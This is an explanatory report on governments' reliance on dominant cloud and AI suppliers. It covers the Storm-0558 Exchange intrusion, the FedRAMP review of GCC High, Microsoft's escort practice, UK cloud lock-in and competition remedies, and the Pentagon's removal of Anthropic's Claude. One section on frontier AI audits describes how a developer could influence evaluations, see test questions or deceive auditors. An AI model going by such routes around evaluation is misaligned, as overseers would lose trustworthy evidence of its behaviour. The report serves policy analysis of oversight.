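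Exchange Online is an email service that organisations rent from Microsoft. When somebody logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for government mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's software led the mail server to accept consumer signatures for organisations' accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 forge tokens for almost any Exchange Online mailbox. It broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

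The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, based on a log event called MailItemsAccessed. Exchange logs this event when a program opens items in a mailbox, and records which program it was. The team knew which programs normally read the department's mail, and in mid-June the alert flagged an unfamiliar one. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the analysts followed this one up and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. In *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, wrote that they knew of no other log that would have detected the intrusion.

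Microsoft sold this log only as part of a premium audit product, which the State Department had through its G5 licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought it. According to Federal News Network, a senior CISA official told reporters that most organisations using Microsoft 365 and similar platforms did not pay for premium logging.

The Commerce Department learned of the break-in from Microsoft on 23 June and asked for the logs. Microsoft switched on premium logging, which captured only activity from then on. It had never collected the earlier data for customers without the premium licence, so Commerce could not have bought it afterwards. Microsoft drew on its internal logs and shared parts of the record with Commerce. Its first reports dated the theft to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June.

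The British victims had no premium logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft's initial advice led the centre to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. The centre needlessly spent two days collecting as many devices as it could.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand. It stopped in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old, so a key it had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023. Microsoft also lacked the logs to establish how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. In November it told the board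 that it had found no such file containing the key. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, so for six months customers were judging their own risk by an explanation that Microsoft could not support.

The dispute over paying for logs began before the intrusion. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a supplier's software. Some members of Congress then criticised Microsoft for charging extra for logging, and Microsoft made it free to agencies for one year. CISA pressed for a broader change for more than a year before Microsoft agreed to one in July 2023, within weeks of the State Department's discovery. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised its standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types at no extra cost, and doubled the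 default retention period to 180 days. After a pilot with some agencies, CISA announced in February 2024 that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence.

Free logs help only customers that can interpret them. The board heard that few organisations analysed the email-access log in detail, and the State Department drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access to build its alert. CISA published a guide to using the new logs in January 2025, but a small agency would still need someone with time to follow it.

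Concentration explains little of the break-in. Google, AWS and Oracle are also large companies, and all had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise one that it never issued. Microsoft's market position does help explain the damage, because a single key opened mailboxes in several governments. It also helped the response, because once the State Department had reported the intrusion, Microsoft could search for the same key across all its customers. It found 21 more affected organisations, and the board says that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims.

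Responsibility for the missing logs is harder to assign. Microsoft sold the log openly and most agencies chose not to buy it, so the problem was not a gap in the contract. Their choice is consistent with purchasing departments valuing audit evidence less than the public does. The board found that some other cloud companies also charged for detailed logging, so the practice was not unique to the dominant supplier of government email. Microsoft then dropped the charge, even though its federal customers were no freer to leave than before. This is evidence against the simplest hold-up prediction and supports Hirschman's point that complaints can influence a supplier, although in this case they succeeded only after two major breaches.

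### Approval without the diagrams

Logs record what has already happened, so a reviewer needs to know a system's design and configuration to judge beforehand whether it is safe. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for all US agencies, spent most of five years trying to get this information about Microsoft's GCC High, a suite of office services for highly sensitive but unclassified data. ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, reconstructed the review in 2026 from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews.

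FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole suite. The reviewers then asked for a diagram of email alone, but never received one with enough detail. FedRAMP broke off the talks in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

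By then much of the government was using GCC High. FedRAMP's rules allowed a department to approve a service itself and use it while the central review continued. The Justice Department had done so in early 2020, and other agencies and defence contractors followed. At a meeting in December 2023, the Justice official who had approved the service sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says that the two events are unconnected.) A new FedRAMP team reopened the review in 2024, reviewed only two of the suite's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High that December, with conditions and a warning to buyers. The team wrote that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the service.

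The GCC High case is unusually direct evidence that lock-in can decide the outcome of an audit. Market concentration mattered less. Amazon and Google also sold cloud services to the government, but that was little help to a department that had already moved its staff and records to GCC High. The government had also weakened its position by letting departments use the product before the review was finished. Making them wait would have left the government able to refuse the product, though the wait could have lasted years.

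### Who maintains the Pentagon's cloud

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. In about 2016, Microsoft began using a workaround that let its engineers abroad, including in China, work on the department's systems. An engineer would take on a repair job, meet an American "digital escort" on a video call and send the escort commands. The escort, who had a security clearance, pasted them into the Pentagon's system. ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025.

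Escorts often knew too little to judge what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job from $18 an hour, and its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it used automated code reviews and other controls in addition to the escorts. ProPublica did not identify any attack carried out this way, but noted that one would be difficult to detect.

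Accounts differ on how much officials knew. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement. A former Microsoft manager recalled that, about a decade ago, Pentagon officials asked him who would be working on their cloud and suggested hiring Americans, which he considered too expensive. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the escorts. A spokesman for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, at first could not find anyone who had heard of them.

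ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel". Microsoft did not mention that some of these people were foreigners working abroad, and DISA accepted the plan. A former contractor had complained about the escorts to DISA's inspector general in 2024. The inspector general's office interviewed him and three others, decided that the matter was for management, and closed the case.

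Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems soon after the first article. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 the defense secretary announced an investigation, a new third-party audit and a letter of concern, which is milder than the formal notice that can lead to a contract being terminated. In September the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and, according to ProPublica, required them to keep records of any maintenance by foreign engineers. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had confirmed using a similar arrangement in GCC, its lower-cost government cloud.

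Outsiders exposed the fault and the penalty was light, as the theory of reluctant officials predicts. The case is weaker evidence about concentration, because ProPublica could not establish whether Microsoft's rivals used escorts too. Better logs might not have helped much, because an ordinary access log would show the escort's account, not the engineer who supplied the commands. To find the engineer, an auditor would have needed staff interviews, session recordings or the kind of maintenance record that the Pentagon now requires.

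### Audits of AI models

Complete logs and source code would still leave much of an AI model's behaviour unexplained, because that behaviour depends on the model's weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Auditors therefore test the model and examine how the developer trains and protects it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence such an audit deserves. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art.

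Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. At higher levels the auditor takes still less for granted, and at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. By their account, no government can currently obtain an audit that would reliably catch a developer determined to deceive. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo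 Research. These organisations would gain from demand for deeper audits, but they also know at first hand how much access developers give.

Developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that relies on this access. Developers have similar influence over assessments by AI safety institutes unless the law gives the institutes a right of access.

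The tests also run largely on the developer's computers. An institute can keep its questions, scoring programs and simulated networks on its own machines, but a closed model runs on servers that belong to the developer or its cloud partner. The developer could therefore see the questions, unless the two sides have arranged otherwise, and the institute must trust that it is testing the version that customers will use. Open-weight models avoid both problems if the institute has enough accelerators. If it rents them, it may be renting from a company with a stake in the developer, given Microsoft's links to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic. The developer could instead install a closed model on a machine that the institute controls, but it would then have to trust the institute to protect the weights.

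Auditors paid by the supplier have a further reason to be cautious. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company hires and pays the firm that assesses it. FedRAMP recognised the conflict of interest and encouraged assessors to pass on their doubts in confidence. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms that assessed GCC High, privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

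### The suppliers' case for limits

Suppliers have good reasons to resist some inspections. A map of where a cloud decrypts its data or a copy of a model's weights would be valuable to an attacker. Source code and training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor may later work for a competitor. The internal logs of a shared cloud contain other customers' activity. After the 2023 intrusion, law and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the US government about victims without their consent, and the company suggested that the government get a warrant for some employees' names. A company with thousands of public customers cannot host a separate inspection for each.

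Most of these objections are about who sees the evidence and where. Inspectors with security clearances can read sensitive documents on the supplier's premises without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms. A cloud provider can also filter its logs so that each customer sees only its own.

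Third-party attestation reduces the number of inspections because one accredited firm examines the system and certifies the result for every customer, as FedRAMP's assessors do. But the customers then depend on the questions the firm asked. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos and not directly to federal officials, and Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the people under escort could be foreign. Confidentiality can also keep evidence from other overseers. The Pentagon treats suppliers' security plans as proprietary, so outside experts could not question Microsoft's wording until ProPublica obtained a copy of the company's plan.

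In the dispute over GCC High, Microsoft objected that the diagrams FedRAMP's reviewers requested were difficult to draw and had no standard format. Clearances and non-disclosure agreements would not have settled this, since the reviewers already worked for the government. By 2024, refusing authorisation would have disrupted several agencies, so the reviewers needed a milder penalty. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended one that year, proposing that CISA check annually which security practices the major cloud providers follow, publish the results, and name any company that refused to provide the information.

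## What makes it hard for a government to change cloud supplier?

A department that wants to leave its cloud provider must copy its data, rewrite some of its programs, replace software licences and retrain staff while keeping public services running. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the cloud market for almost two years and reported in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that less than 1% of customers change provider in a year.

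### Moving the data and the programs

Cloud companies charge an egress fee for each gigabyte a customer transfers to another provider. If the fee were five pence, a department with a petabyte of records (a million gigabytes) would pay £50,000 to move them once, which is small compared with the wages of the engineers who plan the move. But if it kept the records with one provider and copied them to another every month for analysis, it would pay £600,000 a year. Such a fee therefore discourages using two clouds at once more than it discourages switching from one to another. The CMA found that egress fees most burden small customers and those who use the cloud largely to store data.

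Governments can rarely switch suppliers all at once, however. A tax office cannot close for a month, so it has to run the old and new systems together, pass data between them and compare the results before it switches the old one off. Google, AWS and Microsoft began waiving egress fees for departing customers in early 2024, but their conditions did not suit a gradual move. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, each company allowed 60 days. AWS's credit covered one transfer of the data a customer had in storage, although the CMA expected customers to send some of it more than once. Microsoft gave its credit only after a customer had left its cloud, Azure, completely and cancelled every subscription, so a department that moved one service at a time got nothing.

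Programs are harder to move than data. Cloud providers sell similar services, but the features differ, and so do the commands that programs use to run them. A benefits system might keep its claims in a database that only one provider sells. To move the system, engineers would have to find the nearest equivalent database elsewhere, convert the records, rewrite every command that reads or changes them, and test the result. They could move everything except the database, but the system might then become too slow, because data takes longer to travel between two clouds than within one. The French cloud company OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle to switching because overcoming them takes so many resources (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

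Permissions also make switching difficult. Each provider has its own identity and access management (IAM) system, with rules that determine which people and programs may open what. A large department may have thousands of these rules to recreate. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running packaged programs across many machines, makes programs easier to move, but they still depend on the provider's storage, network and permissions.

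A department also has to rebuild its safeguards. The State Department's alert, for example, depended on one Microsoft log event. To replace an alert like that, analysts would have to work from whatever the new supplier recorded and relearn what normal activity looked like. A department that changes supplier to get better audit terms may therefore detect less at first.

Staff who know one provider's tools need time to learn another's, and the Competition and Markets Authority lists the lack of transferable skills as one of the deterrents to switching. The British government's cloud strategy suggests keeping a team with experience of more than one provider, which is feasible for a large ministry but probably not for a district council with three engineers.

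### Licences, discounts and tenders

Microsoft sells both a cloud service, Azure, and software that customers run on cloud services, such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server. A department that moves from Azure to AWS may still need this software, which AWS has to buy from Microsoft. The CMA found that, for some products, Microsoft's wholesale price to AWS and Google can be higher than the retail price it charges some of its own cloud customers. If Microsoft charged an Azure customer £100 and AWS £120 for the same software, AWS would have to absorb the £20 difference or pass it on to the department. In most cases, customers also cannot use the Microsoft licences they already own on AWS or Google, so they would have to pay for the software again if they moved.

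Large customers often promise to spend a fixed sum over several years in return for a discount. If a customer then moves some of its work to a rival, it still owes the promised sum, so it saves less than the rival's price suggests. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority nevertheless concluded that rivals could compete profitably against these discounts, and that the discounts in their current form did not harm competition.

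The Crown Commercial Service, the British government's central purchasing agency, negotiates agreements with six companies (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and HPE) that set discounts and minimum terms any public body can use. Smaller providers complained that these agreements direct public money to the six, according to the CMA's *Appendix K*, which covers public procurement.

The tender rules also make it easy to stay with the same supplier. Most public bodies have bought cloud services through G-Cloud, a catalogue of about 31,000 approved products from which buyers can choose a supplier without a competition. Cabinet Office officials told the CMA that existing cloud customers might have been less inclined to hold a competition because changing provider would mean egress fees and engineering costs. In November 2023, the Crown Commercial Service launched an alternative, Cloud Compute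 2, which requires buyers to invite competing bids. The Government Digital Service says departments generally still prefer G-Cloud.

Oracle also said that public bodies may not be allowed to accept a short-term loss on switching in return for a later gain. In the earlier example of a £60 million move that saves £10 million a year, a department would have to find the £60 million at the start and wait six years to recover it. The department might be unable to do this within an annual budget, even if the move is good value over a decade.

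The CMA attributed the strong position of AWS and Microsoft in the public sector to the barriers that all customers face, not to procurement. The two causes are hard to separate, because a buyer is most tempted to award a contract without competition when switching supplier would be expensive. The CMA itself noted that the cloud strategies of the NHS and the Ministry of Defence recommended "hyperscale" cloud, although central policy is for departments to use a range of vendors.

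### The competition authority's investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the cloud market for a year and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. The CMA appointed a four-person inquiry group from its panel. According to the timeline in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the group published market research and working papers, held hearings with AWS, Microsoft and Google, and invited comments on its provisional findings before reporting in July 2025. It also requested information from the companies and read some of their internal documents.

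AWS and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had between 5% and 10%. AWS and Microsoft alone would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and adding Google puts even the lowest estimate above the American threshold for high concentration. AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. The inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well.

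The evidence on prices is less clear. Some had risen in recent years and others had fallen. The CMA's best-known figure, that customers might be overpaying by £500 million a year, is an illustration and not an estimate. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5% above the competitive level, the same services would have cost £10 billion in a competitive market:

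£10.5bn − (£10.5bn ÷ 1.05) = £0.5bn

The inquiry group chose the 5% to show the scale of the issue, and the *Summary* gives no measurement of the actual gap.

In 2025 the CMA did not think AI had yet changed competition between cloud companies. Few customers other than AI developers rented accelerators, and AI features had limited influence on which provider customers chose. The CMA expected these features to matter more over time, and noted that AWS, Microsoft and Google were much stronger in AI than other cloud companies.

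None of the public bodies that the CMA spoke to had ever switched from one cloud to another, though *Appendix K* does not say how many there were. The Government Digital Service attributed this to departments still moving old systems out of their own data centres. Departments that have not finished moving to the cloud have little reason to change supplier, so the absence of switching is weaker evidence of lock-in than it first appears. It will become stronger evidence if it continues after the old systems have gone.

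The CMA could not calculate each company's share of public spending on cloud because providers classify their customers differently. One may file a hospital under "health" and another under "public sector". AWS has 56% of hosting spending in G-Cloud records, but Microsoft is not among the ten largest hosting suppliers, perhaps because its sales are recorded under resellers' names. The Cabinet Office told the CMA that these gaps made it difficult to measure the effect of its own policies. An auditor would have the same difficulty finding out whether departments were becoming more dependent on Microsoft.

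### Are the customers satisfied or stuck?

ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* describes how both companies disputed the CMA's findings. They say customers stay because the service is good. AWS has claimed that government departments save up to 60% by using it and will remain customers only while it delivers quality and value. Large providers do benefit from their size, because they have lower average costs, offer more services and can spread the expense of a security team over more customers. The CMA's own witnesses praised the providers' quality and innovation.

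The switching rate doesn't show whether governments are locked in to a cloud supplier, because satisfied customers and trapped customers both stay. The locked-in customer Farrell and Klemperer describe, for example, never leaves despite paying more than a rival would charge. A supplier's high profits don't show it either, since they could come from market power or from lower costs and better products.

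Data on new customers is more informative because they have no old cloud to leave. The CMA looked at this data, among other measures, and expected AWS and Microsoft to keep their lead. This favours the suppliers' explanation, at least for the first purchase, but it does not show whether the same customers would choose the same supplier five years later if moving were free.

The licensing evidence suggests that quality is not the only reason customers use Azure. Customers use certain Microsoft products disproportionately on Azure compared with AWS and Google, and the CMA thought the difference was too large for licensing to have played no part. Microsoft also charges a rival more for the same software than it charges some of its own customers, which better data centres would not explain. Scale and quality probably explain much of the two companies' success in winning customers, while switching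 costs help them keep those customers on terms that a new buyer might refuse.

### Warnings from inside the state

Government officials were worried about their bargaining position before the CMA reported. In 2024 a paper by Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a consultant to the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office, circulated in Whitehall. According to Data Center Dynamics, he warned that lock-in was already weakening the government's negotiating power and that the public sector could be unable to negotiate favourable terms within a decade. He estimated that AWS and Azure each accounted for about 45% of government cloud spending.

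Nesbitt-Smith was proposing a central marketplace of ready-made cloud environments, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and the decade is his forecast. His set-up figures are more concrete. Departments often needed six to nine months and more than £500,000 to get a cloud environment running. A department that wanted a second provider as a fallback would presumably have to spend much of that time and money again.

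The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), based on earlier audits and interviews with senior officials and major suppliers, found that the government had no shared strategy for dealing with the few very large companies that dominate technology markets. Fifteen people managed its relationships with 19 strategic digital suppliers. The government also lacked good information on what departments planned to buy and how well suppliers had performed, so it could not make full use of its size in negotiations. Part of its weak bargaining position therefore comes from poor records and too few staff, which it could improve without any change in the market.

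The auditors also learned that commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that would have made a system easier to inspect or replace, and counted the removal as a saving. Technical specialists had written in these requirements, which covered matters such as security, maintainability and interoperability (the ability to work with other systems). Departments then put little effort into managing the supplier after signing. This is close to what the theory predicts when a purchasing department gets the saving now and somebody else bears the cost later. The National Audit Office did not count how often teams removed such requirements.

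The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined two contracts in its 2026 report *Rewiring the state*, whose findings Computer Weekly summarises in *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. One was a ten-year cloud contract worth £472 million that HM Revenue & Customs gave to AWS, the only bidder, in March 2026. The committee treated this as a prime example of market failure.

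A single bid can have several causes. Preparing an offer for a contract of this size is expensive, and a rival will not bid if it expects to lose because of the cost of moving the tax authority's systems. If that happened here, it would support Williamson's prediction about second tenders. But rivals might also have stayed away because the requirements did not suit them or because they expected AWS to be cheaper. Whatever the reason, HMRC had no competing offer it could use to press AWS for better logs or inspection rights, and it has committed itself for ten years.

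The other contract is for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies to bring together health service data. A break clause gives the government the legal right to end the contract in February 2027. The committee urged it to do so, to replace the platform with one built in-house or by a British company, and to publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. The government cannot leave safely without a replacement, and an exit plan written two months before the deadline would leave very little time to build one.

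The committee also asked the government to explain what access Palantir has to patient data, under which law, who authorised it and when, and whether anyone had consulted the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The committee had to ask these basic questions in public even though the system was already in use. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the government, doubted that ministers would adopt more than a handful of the recommendations, because he thought select committees draw attention to problems but don't bring about change.

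### Voluntary promises and European law

The CMA's inquiry group had recommended investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status would let the CMA impose legally binding rules on their conduct. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies and promised to review progress after six months. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

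The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the commitments. Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who leave, including those who move only one service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for data that customers send between clouds in daily use, build direct links between their data centres, and set up a process for customers and rivals to request better connections. The companies agreed to write the fee promises into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce those promises themselves, but the CMA cannot fine either company for breaking its commitments.

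Opinions differed on whether this was enough. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry group, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, while Simon Hansford of Civo, a small British provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Kirkwood points out that several of the promises repeat what the companies already had to do in the European Union.

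The EU Data Act became law in January 2024 and has applied in most respects since September 2025. As adopted, it lets a customer leave a cloud provider on no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results on the new service, and providers of more specialised services must offer open interfaces free of charge. British departments have no rights under the Act, but AWS and Microsoft have extended parts of it to them.

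| | EU customers, by law | UK customers of AWS and Microsoft, by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data out in order to leave | At cost since January 2024; free from 12 January 2027 | Free for at least 180 days |
| Sending data between clouds in daily use | At cost | At cost |
| Common technical standards | Binding once the EU adopts them | The companies have promised to follow the EU's |

Neither set of rules covers the price of Microsoft's software on rival clouds. The CMA saw no material progress on licensing in the months after its inquiry, and in May 2026 it opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. Under the threat of regulation, both companies gave better terms to customers who could not easily leave, as Microsoft had done with its security logs in 2023. They conceded most readily on fees that European law was about to abolish anyway. Microsoft made no such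 concession on licensing, where its advantage over competitors is probably worth much more than those fees.

The CMA gave its first progress report on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft had dropped their fees for leaving, begun to connect their data centres to rivals' and introduced AI tools to help customers move. AWS had expected its link to Azure in the summer, but Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) still described it as a public preview in mid-October. The CMA now wants the companies to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move whole systems between them. It plans another update in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is also keeping the option of a full cloud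 investigation under review.

On the same day, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, server software and databases. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with those of other companies. The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would not itself change any price. The CMA would still have to write licensing rules, so a department that wants to run Microsoft software on AWS is unlikely to get relief until later in 2027.

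The CMA is still studying the technical barriers. On 19 November it sent a questionnaire about IAM and Kubernetes, with replies due on 3 December. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) notes that the questionnaire also asks developers how easily they can switch. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new arrangements. If very few customers leave even when egress is free, the fees were never the main obstacle. AI coding agents may help more, since they can do some of the rewriting, though officials will still have to test and approve a system that pays pensions.

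### A government that moved

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has completed a large migration, though of email rather than a whole cloud platform. In October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook to the open-source products Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. Transferring over 100 million emails and calendar entries took about six months. By December the state had also replaced Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice on almost 80% of its workstations outside the tax administration.

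The state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against one-off spending of €9 million in 2026. The change would then pay for itself in just over seven months, but these are the ministry's own figures, and the €9 million covers only one year of a programme that began earlier. The remaining fifth of the workstations are harder to switch. Many of them run specialist applications that depend on Word or Excel, and the state has to adapt or replace those applications before it can drop Microsoft there. Email was easier to move because it follows open standards that many suppliers support.

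## What happened when the Pentagon dropped an AI supplier?

Hardly any public body has changed cloud provider, but in March 2026 the US Department of Defense gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's Claude models from all its systems. The dispute was over what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic sued, and the government had to file emails and internal memos that would normally have stayed private.

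### What the Pentagon depended on

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

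Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Many users reached it through Palantir, which built Claude into its Maven Smart System, a digital mission control that the military used in its Iran campaign. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it summarised information and could not fire a weapon.

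Claude Gov, the military's version of Claude, had looser terms than the public one. Its users could, for example, analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks a target by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it.

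### From a contract term to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a term cannot forbid any use the law allows, leaving only the law and the department's own policies as limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

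Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

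The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. That evening, OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks.

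Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer nevertheless ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

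### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
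| Main safeguards | A written finding that nothing less intrusive would do, and an explanation to congressional committees | The same written finding, and a chance for the supplier to respond, which an agency can delay in an emergency |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Judge Lin blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August | The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

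The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, so a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), read the 2018 Act much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither word required a bad motive. (CCIA is an industry association that filed a brief in support of Anthropic.)

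Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

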